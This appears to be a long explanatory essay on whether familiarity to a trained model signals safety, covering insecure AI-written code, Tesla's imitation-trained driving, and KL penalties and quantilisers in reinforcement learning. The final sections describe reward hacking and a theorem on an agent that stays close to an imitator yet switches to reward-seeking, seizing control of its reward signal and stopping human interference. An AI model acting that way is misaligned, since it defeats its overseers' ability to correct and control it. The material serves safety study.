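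Guo and colleagues then tried to pick out the correct lines from several candidates. One method, majority voting, chooses the candidate most similar to all the others. This again treats familiarity as a sign of correctness, and it fails when most candidates share the same mistake. With voting across the seven models, an average of 51% of the chosen lines that resembled either the buggy or the fixed version were closer to the fix. A classifier they trained on about 100,000 bug fixes did slightly worse, at 47.5%. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before it answers, reproduced the exact bug nearly as often (65 times) as the exact fix (76 times).

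### Security flaws in code that works

A security flaw is harder to notice than an ordinary bug because the program can still do everything its user asked for. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how often current coding agents leave such flaws in working code. For each of 150 real vulnerabilities, they removed a function, a file or a larger part of the affected project. The agent had to write the missing code from a description that never mentioned security. Hidden tests then checked whether the code worked and whether a known attack succeeded against it.

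The six agents, all based on frontier models, wrote working code for 74% to 91% of the 450 tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 16% to 25%. Claude Fable 5 did best, at 25.1%. The researchers chose places where people had already made serious mistakes and favoured complicated ones, so these are not failure rates for everyday programming. Several of the researchers work for Alibaba, whose model Qwen3.8-Max was one of the six and also helped to write the tests. It finished in the middle, so there is no obvious sign that its role in writing the tests helped it.

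Since the first code assistants, their code has been less reliably secure than functional. According to the review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), Asare and colleagues tested Copilot in situations where programmers had introduced vulnerabilities in C and C++, and it reproduced the vulnerable code more often than the fix. On BaxBench, a later benchmark of web applications, attacks succeeded against about half of the programs that worked correctly.

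### An unguarded memory allocation

A typical flaw of this kind fits on one line. In the language C, a program that needs room for $n$ whole numbers can ask for it like this:

```c
int* buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

Each number usually takes 4 bytes, so the line requests $4n$ bytes. On a system that stores sizes in 32 bits, the result of the multiplication starts again from zero at $2^{32}$. If $n$ is $2^{30}+1$, or 1,073,741,825, then

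$$4n = 2^{32} + 4 \equiv 4 \pmod{2^{32}}$$

The program reserves 4 bytes, enough for one number, and then starts writing more than a billion numbers there. The extra numbers overwrite other parts of memory, and an attacker who supplies them may be able to take control of the program. A safe version first checks that $n$ is at most 1,073,741,823. On a 64-bit system, a 32-bit $n$ is too small to cause the problem.

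Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of such allocations in the training data have no guard. A model that fits the data perfectly gives the unguarded version a probability of 0.95, or an unfamiliarity of 0.05 nats, and the guarded version a probability of 0.05, or 3.0 nats. A monitor that raises an alarm above 2 nats would flag the safe code and miss the flaw. Many of the unguarded lines in the training data could be harmless because $n$ is a small fixed number there, but the same line is dangerous when $n$ comes from a file sent by a stranger.

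Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, found this pattern in code from all seven models they tested. Of the 3,500 pieces of code the models wrote for security-sensitive tasks, 55.8% contained at least one flaw. Blain and Noiseux founded the security company Cobalt AI and used its analysis tool, so they have an interest in finding many flaws that other tools miss. They report that six rival tools together missed 98% of the flaws that theirs had "formally proven" in a smaller set.

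That phrase overstates what the method shows. For an allocation like this one, the tool uses a mathematical solver to check whether any 32-bit value of $n$ makes the multiplication wrap round. Such a value always exists, so the proof does not show that an attacker could get it into the program. The researchers made six of seven selected flaws cause real failures, but seven is a small sample. They also did not test the most capable models available at the time.

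### Is training frequency the cause?

Blain and Noiseux suggest that the models omit the guard because C code on the internet "overwhelmingly lacks overflow guards", but they did not count how often the guards are missing. The exact copies that GPT-4o wrote are better evidence that flaws pass from training data into new code, at least for famous bugs.

Similar flaws in code from different companies' models might also be a sign of shared training data. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) gave ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini the same three office tasks. Nine of 17 types of flaw appeared in code from all three models, but this overlap could come from the identical tasks rather than shared data. The study also used an AI reviewer that was told to list no more than five problems in each of the nine scripts. It listed five every time, 45 in total, so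 the study could hardly have found that one model was much safer than another.

The dates in Jesse and colleagues' study suggest that Codex did not simply memorise the bugs. Programmers had fixed every bug in the collection by February 2019, and OpenAI gathered Codex's training data in 2020 or later. If that data included these projects, it most likely contained the corrected lines, though old copies may have survived elsewhere. Another possible explanation is that the surrounding code misleads both programmers and models. The bugs that Codex reproduced had lasted for a median of 265 recorded changes to their projects before someone fixed them, compared with 106 for the bugs it avoided.

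The best evidence on how surrounding code affects security comes from *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026). The researchers gave agents the same task twice in real C and C++ projects, once where similar code elsewhere in the project was secure and once where it was insecure. The share of secure solutions was 35 percentage points lower on average when the similar code was insecure. Every agent did worse, including those based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each agent used the same model in both conditions, so the frequency of flaws in its training data cannot explain the difference.

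The effect was much smaller when the agents wrote new web applications that did not depend on the existing ones. Insecure neighbouring applications lowered the share of correct and secure programs by 3.4 percentage points compared with no neighbours. Insecure neighbours whose flaws could not occur in the new application made little difference, which suggests that the agents were copying particular patterns. When asked to explain the insecure code they had written for the C and C++ projects, the agents said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed code elsewhere in the project. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but here it agrees with the experiment.

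The prompt also affects the ratio of bugs to fixes. When Jesse and colleagues inserted an automatically generated comment describing what the code should do, the largest Codex model's ratio fell from 1.96 bugs per fix to 1.03. Those comments were generated from the corrected code, so they may have revealed part of the fix. Comments generated from the buggy code still lowered the ratio to 1.56 for Codex, but raised it for the other two model families.

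A general request for security reduces flaws much less than a specific description does. When Blain and Noiseux told five models to follow good security practice and guard against overflow, the share of flawed programs fell only from 64.8% to 60.8%. Results for memory allocation barely improved. The findings fit their view that the models have a strong habit from training, but do not show where the habit came from.

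Some flaws may be harder to avoid than others. Datta, Aljohani and Do (2025), in *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion*, tested five open models on 1,404 tasks. Only about half of the programs were secure on tasks that tested for predictable "random" numbers, compared with 83% to 93% on tasks that tested for passwords written into the code. Programmers are known for writing passwords into code, so how common a flaw is in human code would not alone predict such a large gap.

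Training frequency is therefore a likely cause of some flaws, especially exact copies, but context has a larger measured effect on current agents. A direct test would train otherwise identical models on data with different shares of guarded allocations. None of these studies ran this test, and the developers of the models that Jesse and colleagues tested had not published the training data. Which cause is responsible matters little for the familiarity argument, because a flaw scores as familiar whether it is common in the training data or matches the rest of the project.

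### Checks that do not rely on familiarity

A model can often recognise a flaw that it has just written. Blain and Noiseux asked models to review the security of 89 flawed programs the models had written, and they identified the flaw in 70. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, agents found the vulnerability they had introduced in 69.9% of cases. The models therefore use knowledge in review that they do not reliably apply when writing. However, both tests included only flawed programs. A reviewer that called every program insecure would have scored 100%, so these figures do not measure how often the models would raise false alarms.

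Asking a model to list likely vulnerabilities before it writes code helps less. Yan, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws*, and it reduced insecure code by 1.9% on average and by 12.4% for GPT-4o. They also ran the finished code through CodeQL, a program that searches for known types of flaw, and gave the models its findings. Every model then repaired some of the flaws in its code. CodeQL uses rules that security specialists wrote, so its feedback does not depend on how common the code is.

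Datta and colleagues repeated such a cycle three times, and the share of secure programs rose from 70.7% to 79.4%, with the largest gain in the first round. The same detector was used to provide feedback and grade the result, so some of the gain may come from code that passes the detector's checks without being safer. *SoK* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 149 papers on AI and code, cites evidence that repeated revision can also add vulnerabilities, even while the code improves on ordinary tests.

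Security-specific training is meant to change what the model writes in the first place. A survey by Yan and colleagues describes SecureCode, a method that rewards a model for working code and for secure code. It improved security but needed expensive training and labelled data. Its rewards distinguish a common flaw from a less common fix, which imitation alone does not do. The survey also found that further training often fails to meet its security goals, so developers still have to test the result.

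Machine-checked proof gives the strongest assurance. For the memory allocation, the proof must show that $4n$ stays below $2^{32}$ for every $n$ the program accepts. The guard keeps $n$ at or below $2^{30}-1$, so $4n$ is at most $2^{32}-4$. A proof checker verifies each step, and the result does not depend on how likely the code is or who wrote it.

A proof covers only the property someone has stated. It can show that a program never writes outside its memory, but it can't show that the program reveals medical records only to the right people unless someone has specified who those people are. Similarly, in the *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, coding agents almost never secured code whose safety depended on a policy that the task description left out.

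## Driving systems that learn from how people usually drive

A car that learns by imitating people can acquire their common bad habits. Rolling through stop signs is a well-documented example. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver supervises. Tesla first programmed it to roll through stop signs, then removed the function, and later trained a new system on drivers who mostly rolled through them too.

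### From a programmed rolling stop to a learned one

In October 2020, Tesla sent a small group of test users an update that let their cars roll through all-way stops, intersections where every driver must stop, at up to 5.6 mph. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, lists seven conditions for this. The driver had to switch the function on, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph with good visibility. There could be no pedestrians, cyclists or relevant moving cars nearby, and every road into the intersection needed a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition was not met, the car stopped completely.

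Tesla met the regulator twice in January 2022 and then recalled all 53,822 cars with the software, although it knew of no crashes or injuries from the rolling-stop function. Engineers had written the behaviour as an explicit rule, so they could fix it with an update that switched the rule off. A second recall, in February 2023, covered 362,758 cars. Fortune (2023) reports that the regulator's examples of unsafe behaviour again included failing to stop completely.

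In August 2023, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, livestreamed a drive with version 12 of Full Self-Driving (FSD). Musk said that version 11 had more than 300,000 lines of C++ code and that version 12 had almost none of it (Kothari, 2023, *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive*). Version 12 had no line of code for stopping at a stop sign. The system learned from videos recorded by Tesla cars and imitated their drivers.

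Ashok Elluswamy, the head of Tesla's Autopilot software team, said during the drive that, according to Tesla's data, only 0.5% of people actually stop at stop signs. Musk said Tesla had specially trained the system to stop because regulators insisted on it. Even so, at one stop sign the car slowed but drove over the painted line without stopping.

The 0.5% figure depends on how strictly Tesla defines a stop. In the recall report, even 0.1 mph counted as rolling, a standard many careful drivers would fail. Even if the true share of full stops were ten times higher, at 5%, a system that imitated drivers faithfully would still roll through 95% of stop signs, and a likelihood score would correctly rate this behavior as familiar.

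### What rebalancing the data changes

Suppose a driving system learns from 100,000 recorded approaches to stop signs, of which 500 are full stops and 99,500 are rolling ones. A model that fits these data perfectly gives a full stop a probability of 0.005, so a monitor that flags unlikely actions would flag the lawful stop. One way to train the system to stop is to give full stops more weight in its training data.

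If $p$ is the original share of full stops and each one counts $w$ times as much as a rolling stop, the model instead learns the probability

$$q = \frac{wp}{wp + (1-p)}$$

A weight of 199 raises the probability of a full stop to 50%, and a weight of 3,781 raises it to 95%. Deleting all but 26 of the rolling stops would also give 95%. Either way, the model has only 500 real examples of the behaviour the engineers want, so they may prefer to record more. Tesla has a programme of this kind. According to *Article 39*, its safety case for European regulators, trained drivers recorded almost 2 million miles in Europe to provide high-quality training data.

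Rebalancing can also have side effects. Suppose 10,000 of the approaches were to intersections with crossing traffic, and 400 of the 500 full stops happened there because drivers had to wait. The other 90,000 approaches were to empty intersections and included only 100 full stops. At a weight of 3,781, the model comes to a full stop 99% of the time when there is traffic but only 81% of the time when there is none. The share of the training data from busy intersections also rises from 10% to 76%. Engineers could avoid this by setting separate weights for busy and empty intersections, but only if they knew the difference mattered.

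After rebalancing, a high likelihood means that a behaviour is common in the engineers' edited data, not necessarily among drivers. The score now reflects the engineers' judgment that rolling through a stop sign is wrong, but habits that nobody thought to correct keep their original weight.

Stop signs remained a relative weakness in Tesla's later tests. Between June and November 2025, its cars drove fixed routes in six European cities. They handled 2,516 of 2,707 stop signs (92.9%) without the safety driver intervening, the second-lowest rate among 24 types of situation. Tesla reports that none of the failures was safety-critical. It does not break them down by cause, so some may have been unrelated to rolling stops.

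### Keeping up with traffic that exceeds the limit

Regulators made Tesla train its system not to copy common human behaviour at stop signs, but Tesla asked European regulators to let the car follow common human behaviour on speed. The United Nations rules on driver assistance do not permit some of what FSD does, so Tesla applied for exemptions under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval law. Article 39 allows new technology that is at least as safe as the existing rules require. One exemption would let the car exceed the detected speed limit "in certain cases" to suit the surrounding traffic.

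Tesla supported this request with 708 randomly selected moments from its European test fleet. In each one, the car was already exceeding the speed limit it had detected, and at least one other vehicle was travelling in the same direction. Tesla removed the cases below 25 km/h, which left 680. In 668 of these, or 98%, the car was at or below the median speed of the surrounding traffic. In the other 12, it was slightly above the median but never faster than the fastest surrounding vehicle.

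This is a familiarity argument, since it defends the car's speed by showing that other drivers go just as fast. The numbers are good evidence that the car follows fast traffic instead of leading it. They cannot show how often the car exceeds the limit, because Tesla only included moments when it did. They also don't measure danger. If the limit is 80 km/h, the car passes the test at 95 when the median speed is 95, and at 110 when the median is 110. When there is only one other vehicle, that vehicle's speed is the median, so the car can pass by matching a single speeding driver.

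Tesla concludes that the function corrects wrongly detected limits. This is a stronger argument for the function than conformity alone, because other drivers may know the real limit, which makes their speed evidence of it. The strength of that evidence depends on how far their speed is from the detected limit. Suppose the car misreads the limit on 2% of roads. Traffic moving at twice the detected limit might occur on half of the misread roads but only 0.1% of the others, so the chance that the car had misread the limit would be 91%. Traffic moving 10% to 20% above the detected limit might occur on 20% of the misread roads and 40% of the others, so the chance of a misreading would be only 1%. Tesla reports no comparison between detected and posted limits, so corrected mistakes can't be distinguished from ordinary speeding in its study.

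Another argument for matching traffic is safety. Traficom (2026), Finland's transport regulator, cites Tesla's view that a car keeping strictly to the limit could disrupt traffic when other drivers do not. If a car travels at 80 km/h in traffic moving at 100, vehicles behind approach it at 20 km/h and must brake or overtake, either of which can cause a crash. But a car at 100 km/h has 56% more kinetic energy than at 80, so it takes longer to stop and hits harder. Only crash data could show which effect is larger, and Tesla's speed study has none. The study also considers only one car at a time. A large number of cars keeping to the limit would slow everyone down, which cars matching the median speed would not do.

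### What European regulators decided

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, gave the system provisional approval on 10 April 2026. Electrek (2026) reports that drivers keep full legal responsibility and that Tesla must tell RDW about safety-critical incidents. The approved system can adapt its speed to other traffic. Traficom describes this function as a response to an uncertain or inaccurate detected limit, which is narrower than the description in Tesla's request. A separate function, the speed offset, let the driver choose a margin of up to 50% above the detected limit, which would allow 120 km/h on a road with an 80 km/h limit.

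Other EU countries could recognise the Dutch approval or wait for a joint vote. Estonia accepted it despite concerns about speeding because the driver remains responsible, according to Claims Journal (2026). GoAuto (2026) quotes a spokesperson who expected Sweden to vote in favour only if Tesla removed the speeding function. Traficom, the Finnish regulator, was concerned about the frequency of speeding, the same fact Tesla had relied on. Speeding is very common in Finland, so Traficom had to assume that drivers would often speed with the system too. In September, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) asked governments to reject both speed functions. ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) also raised a legal objection.

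The regulators compromised by restricting the speed functions rather than removing them. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that on 3 November RDW approved a cut in the maximum speed offset from 50% to 10%. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), adds that the offset resets to zero whenever the car starts. Other speed functions, presumably including the one that follows traffic, are now off by default. Germany had made its support conditional on the lower cap and a new name for the system, which is now called Tesla Assisted Driving.

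Ten EU countries had accepted the system by then, and Finland followed on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System* (2026). EU-wide approval needs votes from at least 15 countries with a large enough share of the population. The vote is still pending, and ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), published on 1 December, gives 15 December as a possible date.

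### The American investigation into traffic violations

In the United States, NHTSA is investigating more serious violations. On 7 October 2025 it opened PE25012, an investigation into about 2.88 million Teslas with FSD. Its opening document, *ODI Resume* (2025), lists 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. The reports mostly describe cars that ran red lights or entered oncoming lanes. In six crashes, a car using FSD had run a red light at an intersection.

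The investigation began as a preliminary evaluation, which means NHTSA had not yet decided whether the cars had a defect. On 3 December 2025, the agency sent Tesla *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a long list of questions about the software, its warnings and the causes of each crash. By then it had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports.

None of this shows that imitation caused the violations. Neither document identifies a cause, and the investigation covers all versions of FSD, including early ones that relied heavily on hand-written code. Human drivers also run red lights and drive on the wrong side of the road much less often than they make rolling stops, so copying common behaviour is a less plausible explanation for these violations. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. Repeated failures in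 one place could come from misread signals or a map error.

### Does the system crash less often?

A bad habit copied from human drivers might matter less if the system as a whole prevents crashes. Tesla compared North American driving with FSD to manual driving in Teslas with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. The rate of major collisions was 40% to 69% lower with FSD, depending on the type of road, and the rate of minor collisions was 48% to 59% lower.

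But Tesla acknowledges that it could not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the driving, and that drivers may choose to use FSD in easier conditions. This could skew the comparison a lot. Suppose FSD and human drivers are equally safe, with one crash per million miles on easy stretches and ten per million on difficult ones. Drivers travel 90 million easy miles and 10 million difficult ones, using FSD for 60 million of the easy miles and driving the rest themselves. FSD then has 1 crash per million miles and manual driving has 3.25, so FSD appears 69% safer. Tesla compares roads of the same type, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

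The comparison also measures the software and a supervising driver together. A driver who prevents a crash by taking over improves FSD's record, and Tesla counts driver intervention as part of the system's safety.

Tesla's European test cars drove almost 1 million miles with FSD and had no collisions due to its performance. At the 95% confidence level, the true rate could still be as high as about three such collisions per million miles. Test drivers also had no collisions in almost 2 million miles of manual driving.

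In June 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter in which he and Senator Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine Tesla's public claims that FSD is several times safer than human driving. Drawing on a Reuters investigation, they made four criticisms:

- Tesla compared its own airbag crashes with federal figures on crashes where a vehicle needed towing, which include many milder ones.
- It compared its fairly new cars with the whole US fleet, which is much older.
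- It counted a crash against FSD only if the software was active within five seconds of impact, whereas NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds.
- Its automatic reporting can miss crashes that destroy a car's communication system.

The first two criticisms do not apply to Tesla's comparison between its own cars. The other two could apply if Tesla counted crashes the same way in that comparison.

Tesla also gave its published statistics to RDW, the Dutch regulator. Independent researchers called these statistics misleading marketing (NL Times, *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process*, 2026). RDW denied that Tesla had misled it (NL Times, *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data*, 2026). In its account of the approval, RDW reported 24 million km with no relevant incidents (summarised in Alvarez, *Dutch RDW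 goes fully transparent on its Tesla FSD Supervised approval process*, 2026).

Even a perfect comparison of crash rates with human drivers would not show that the habits a system copies from them are harmless. A system that never gets tired could crash less often than people do overall and still cause some crashes by speeding as they do.

### Learning from demonstrations marked as bad

Rebalancing requires engineers to identify the good and bad examples in their data. With millions of recordings, it would be easier to mark a few bad ones and let a model find the rest. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran have developed two methods that do this. Both are forms of offline imitation learning, in which a system learns only from existing recordings.

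The first method, introduced by Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025), in *SafeMIL*, starts with a small set of recordings marked as undesirable and a larger unlabelled set that mixes good and bad behaviour. It repeatedly draws a group of $K$ recordings from each set. If a share $\alpha$ of the unlabelled recordings is good, the unlabelled group contains at least one good recording with probability

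$$1-(1-\alpha)^K$$

For large groups this probability approaches 1, so the group of bad recordings should usually be worse on average. The method trains a network to give every action in every situation a cost between 0 and 1, so that the bad group gets the higher total. It then imitates the unlabelled recordings, weighting each one by $e^{-C/\beta}$, where $C$ is its total predicted cost and $\beta$ is a constant the researchers set to 0.5. This is a learned form of rebalancing. Full stops would count 3,781 times as much as rolling ones, as in the earlier example, if their total predicted cost were about 4.1 lower.

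The method still needs enough good behaviour to work with. The researchers used groups of 128. If 5% of the recordings are good, a group that size almost certainly contains at least one good example. If only 0.5% are good, the share Elluswamy gave for full stops, the chance of that falls to 47%.

Burnwal and colleagues tested SafeMIL on six simulated tasks with 50 bad recordings and 200 unlabelled ones. In three tasks, a robot had to move as fast as possible without breaking a speed limit, and the robot in the bad recordings earned more reward by breaking it. In the other three, the robot had to avoid hazards. The table shows each method's safety cost relative to a reference system that had access to the true rewards and costs. Lower numbers are safer, and a negative number means the method was safer than the reference system.

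| Task | Plain imitation | Best of three earlier methods | SafeMIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, speed limit | 14.7 | 6.9 | 1.2 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 89.8 | 60.4 | 10.2 |
| Ant, speed limit | 38.5 | 25.7 | 0.9 |
| Reach goals | 10.3 | 11.0 | 5.6 |
| Circle near a boundary | 83.4 | 4.8 | 39.2 |
| Press buttons | −10.7 | −15.4 | −10.3 |

SafeMIL was clearly safer on four tasks, and it lost little reward on the three with speed limits. It was much worse than an earlier method on the circling task and no better than plain imitation on the button task. The paper's headline figure, a median improvement of 3.7 times over the best rival, does not show these two results.

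The second method, from Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, allows for recordings that are neither clearly good nor clearly bad. It also learns a cost from marked examples, but uses it to estimate the total future cost, $Q$, of the system's actions. Training then minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}[\log \pi(a\mid s)] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}[Q(s_0,\pi(s_0))]$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's policy and $s_0$ is a starting situation. The first term favours actions that are common in the recordings, and the second penalises actions that the system expects to lead to harm. The weight $\alpha$, which is unrelated to the share of good recordings above, rises when the policy chooses actions that the system expects to cause more harm than those in the recordings.

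OSIL was about 2.8 times safer, on average over the same six tasks, than the best method the researchers compared it with. They did not compare it with SafeMIL. On the circling task, OSIL became less safe as the number of bad examples fell from 50 to 5, but it still did better than the other methods. Burnwal and colleagues say its main limitation is that most of the unlabelled recordings must show the task done well.

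Both methods were tested in small simulations, not at the scale of a commercial driving system. Neither can determine which recordings are bad, so someone has to decide, much as some robot failure monitors need a description of the task. For stop signs, the law settles this, and a car's speed record shows whether it stopped. But a recording of a car driving at 95 km/h in an 80 km/h zone, in line with the traffic around it, would be a good example by Tesla's reasoning and a bad one by the European Transport Safety Council's.

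## A language-model agent held close to a model of human text

The OSIL driving method used imitation for skill and a learned cost function for safety. Developers of language models often do the reverse, using a reward to improve the model's skill and closeness to human text to keep it safe. They first train a model to predict human text, then improve it with *reinforcement learning*, in which a reward function scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. No reward function captures exactly what the developers want, so enough of this training may produce answers that score well but are useless or harmful. A common safeguard is a penalty for departing from a *base policy*, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning.

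This is the familiarity argument applied to actions. If people rarely do the strange things that exploit a faulty reward, a model that stays close to human text should rarely do them either. The weak point is the no-selection premise, because reinforcement learning searches for whatever earns the most reward without too large a penalty for departing from the model of human text.

### The price of an unusual action

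The usual objective, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) give it in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[U(\pi)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0), \qquad D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)=\sum_x \pi(x)\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy being trained, $\pi_0$ the base policy, $U$ the reward and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. The KL divergence compares the probabilities that the two policies give to each answer $x$. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the total divergence is the expected sum of the divergences at each token.

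Suppose some bad event has probability $p$ under the base policy. The smallest change that makes it certain, measured by KL divergence from the base policy, is to drop every answer that does not contain the event and keep the others in their original proportions. Each remaining answer becomes $1/p$ times as likely, so the KL divergence is $\ln(1/p)$. This is 6.9 nats for an event of probability 0.001. For a one-in-a-million event it is 13.8 nats, only twice as much, although the event is a thousand times rarer. Raising the probability of the 0.001 event to one half requires just 2.8 nats.

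How much the agent raises the probability of the bad event depends on $\beta$. The best policy under this objective multiplies each base probability by $e^{U/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the bad event earns 1 point more than anything else, its probability rises from 0.1% to 0.27% at $\beta=1$, to 13% at $\beta=0.2$ and to 96% at $\beta=0.1$. The objective rules out only events that the base policy never produces, because the penalty for those is infinite.

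### Quantilisers and a cap on the risk

A *quantiliser* limits the risk more directly. Jessica Taylor proposed it in a 2016 paper, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced in *New paper* (2015). The agent ranks the base policy's actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction $q$, measured by probability under the base policy, and picks one at random, in proportion to how often the base policy takes it. With $q$ at 0.01, it samples from the best 1%.

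The safety bound takes two lines to derive. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, writes $D(a)$ for the base probability of action $a$ and $Q_q(a)$ for the quantiliser's. The actions that survive the cut have a total base probability of $q$, so rescaling them to 1 divides each by $q$ (an action on the boundary may get less). Therefore $Q_q(a) \le D(a)/q$ for every action, and adding up the harmful ones gives

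$$\Pr_{Q_q}(\text{harm}) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\Pr_{D}(\text{harm})$$

If the base policy does harm with probability 0.1% and $q$ is 0.01, the quantiliser does harm with probability at most 10%. It reaches that limit only if every harmful action is in the top 1%. If harm is unrelated to the ranking, the probability stays at 0.1%.

This is a stronger guarantee than a KL limit of similar size. A policy that never makes any action more than 100 times as likely has a divergence of at most $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats. The converse does not hold, because a policy limited to 4.6 nats can concentrate its divergence on one event and raise that event's probability from 0.1% to about 75%.

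*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, which is safe even if nobody can say which apple is rotten. But it also raises the question of how the designers would estimate the expected error or choose an acceptable level of risk. They need to know how often the base policy does harm. With $q=0.01$, a rate of one in a thousand gives a bound of 10%, but a rate of one in fifty gives a bound of 200%, which rules nothing out.

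MIRI also notes that quantilisers do badly in repeated games. The cap applies to each choice separately, so the permitted increase in probability multiplies across choices. If the base policy takes each step of a three-step plan with probability 1%, it has a one-in-a-million chance of completing the plan, but an agent that quantilises every step at 0.01 could complete it every time.

The kind of mistake in the reward also matters. Carey shows that quantilising gives the best guarantee when the reward overrates some actions because it leaves out harms, but that either plain imitation or full optimisation has a better guarantee when the reward leaves out benefits. In three small tests with deliberately flawed rewards, quantilisers always beat an agent that maximised the reward. In one test, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and the maximiser leaned until it fell over. That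 was the only task where a quantiliser clearly beat plain imitation. Quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation on a pinball game, which was the only task that met the conditions for the guarantee.

### Close to the imitator, far from the person

Both methods need a base policy that rarely does harm. Developers might trust a careful person to serve as that policy, but they have only a model trained to predict what that person would do. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues show that keeping an agent close to the model does not keep it close to the person.

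The simplest proof involves a choice between pressing a button and leaving it alone. The trusted person never presses it. The imitator has learned this almost perfectly, assigning a probability of 0.001 to pressing it. The agent copies the imitator exactly.

- The divergence of the person from the imitator is $\ln(1/0.999)$, or 0.001 nats.
- The divergence of the agent from the imitator is 0.
- The divergence of the agent from the person is infinite, because the agent sometimes does what the person never does.

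Unlike towns on a map, two distributions can both be close to a third in KL divergence and still be far from each other. KL divergence also depends on the order of its arguments. Training an imitator makes KL(human‖imitator) small, and the KL penalty controls KL(agent‖imitator), but safety depends on KL(agent‖human). If the imitator presses the button with probability 0.001, an agent with a reason to press it can do so every time while adding 6.9 nats to its divergence from the imitator.

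More data lowers the imitator's estimate, but the KL penalty grows slowly. A forecaster who has seen someone leave a button alone 998 times might reasonably put the chance of a press next time at 1 in 1,000. After a million observations the estimate is about one in a million, yet the penalty for pressing the button with certainty has only doubled. Even this assumes that the situation stays the same. In a new situation the imitator has less evidence and has to spread its probability more widely. If it considers 20 actions equally likely, the penalty for taking any one of them with certainty is just 3.0 nats. A KL penalty measures only how unusual an action is for the given situation, so it can be weakest in the situations that a detector of unfamiliar inputs would flag.

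### How an unprecedented event opens a gap

The main theorem makes this precise for an idealised imitator based on *Solomonoff induction*. It considers every computer program that could predict the person's actions. A program $\ell$ bits long starts with a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so shorter programs start with more weight. The imitator then shifts weight towards the programs that predict best. No real computer can run this procedure in full, but theorists use it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded prediction.

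For the proof, let $E$ be an event that has never happened before. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a moment when the agent's next action would probably send an email to the White House.

1. Take any program that predicts the person, and write a second version that makes the same predictions until $E$ happens. After $E$, it predicts that the person will pursue the agent's reward as effectively as possible.
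2. The second version is longer by at most $\Delta$ bits, the length of the code that recognises $E$, computes the reward and searches for a good plan. Its starting weight is therefore at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times that of the original.
3. Before $E$, both versions have made identical predictions, so no amount of data can have changed the ratio of their weights.
4. The same trick works for every program. When $E$ happens, at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the imitator's total weight is therefore on programs that predict reward-seeking.
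5. An agent that starts to seek reward at that moment is at most $2^{\Delta}$ times as likely to take any course of action as the imitator predicted, so its divergence for the rest of its life is at most $\Delta \ln 2$.

Written out, for any target value $v$ below the best achievable one, some policy exceeds $v$ with

$$D_{KL}(\pi\|\xi) < \Delta\ln 2, \qquad \Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi(h)) + d$$

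where $\xi$ is the imitator, $h$ is the history so far and $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for something. The constant $d$ covers the code for the search. (The paper's statement divides by $\ln 2$ instead of multiplying, which gives a looser bound that is also true.) The third term is the hardest to interpret. The search needs the number $v\,\xi(h)$ to know when a plan is good enough, and choosing $v$ to make this number simple may mean accepting a slightly lower reward.

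The bound does not depend on how the person behaves. It holds even if the person would never seek reward in this way, because the imitator cannot rule out that they would. The agent also does not need to find $E$ immediately. It can imitate the base policy without using any of its budget, then switch when something unprecedented happens.

Two more conditions must hold before the theorem implies a disaster. First, near-maximal reward has to be harmful, for example because the surest way to get it is to seize control of the reward signal and stop people from interfering. Cohen and colleagues consider that fairly plausible for a very capable agent in the real world, but they assume it here. Second, the agent's budget has to be large enough. They describe $d$ as small but do not give a number. If $\Delta$ were 1,000 bits, the bound would be 693 nats, so the theorem would not show that a budget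 of 20 nats is unsafe. That budget could still be unsafe, because the agent may need far less than the bound. A small allowance per token can also add up to a large lifetime budget. At 0.001 nats per token, the total reaches 693 nats after 693,000 tokens.

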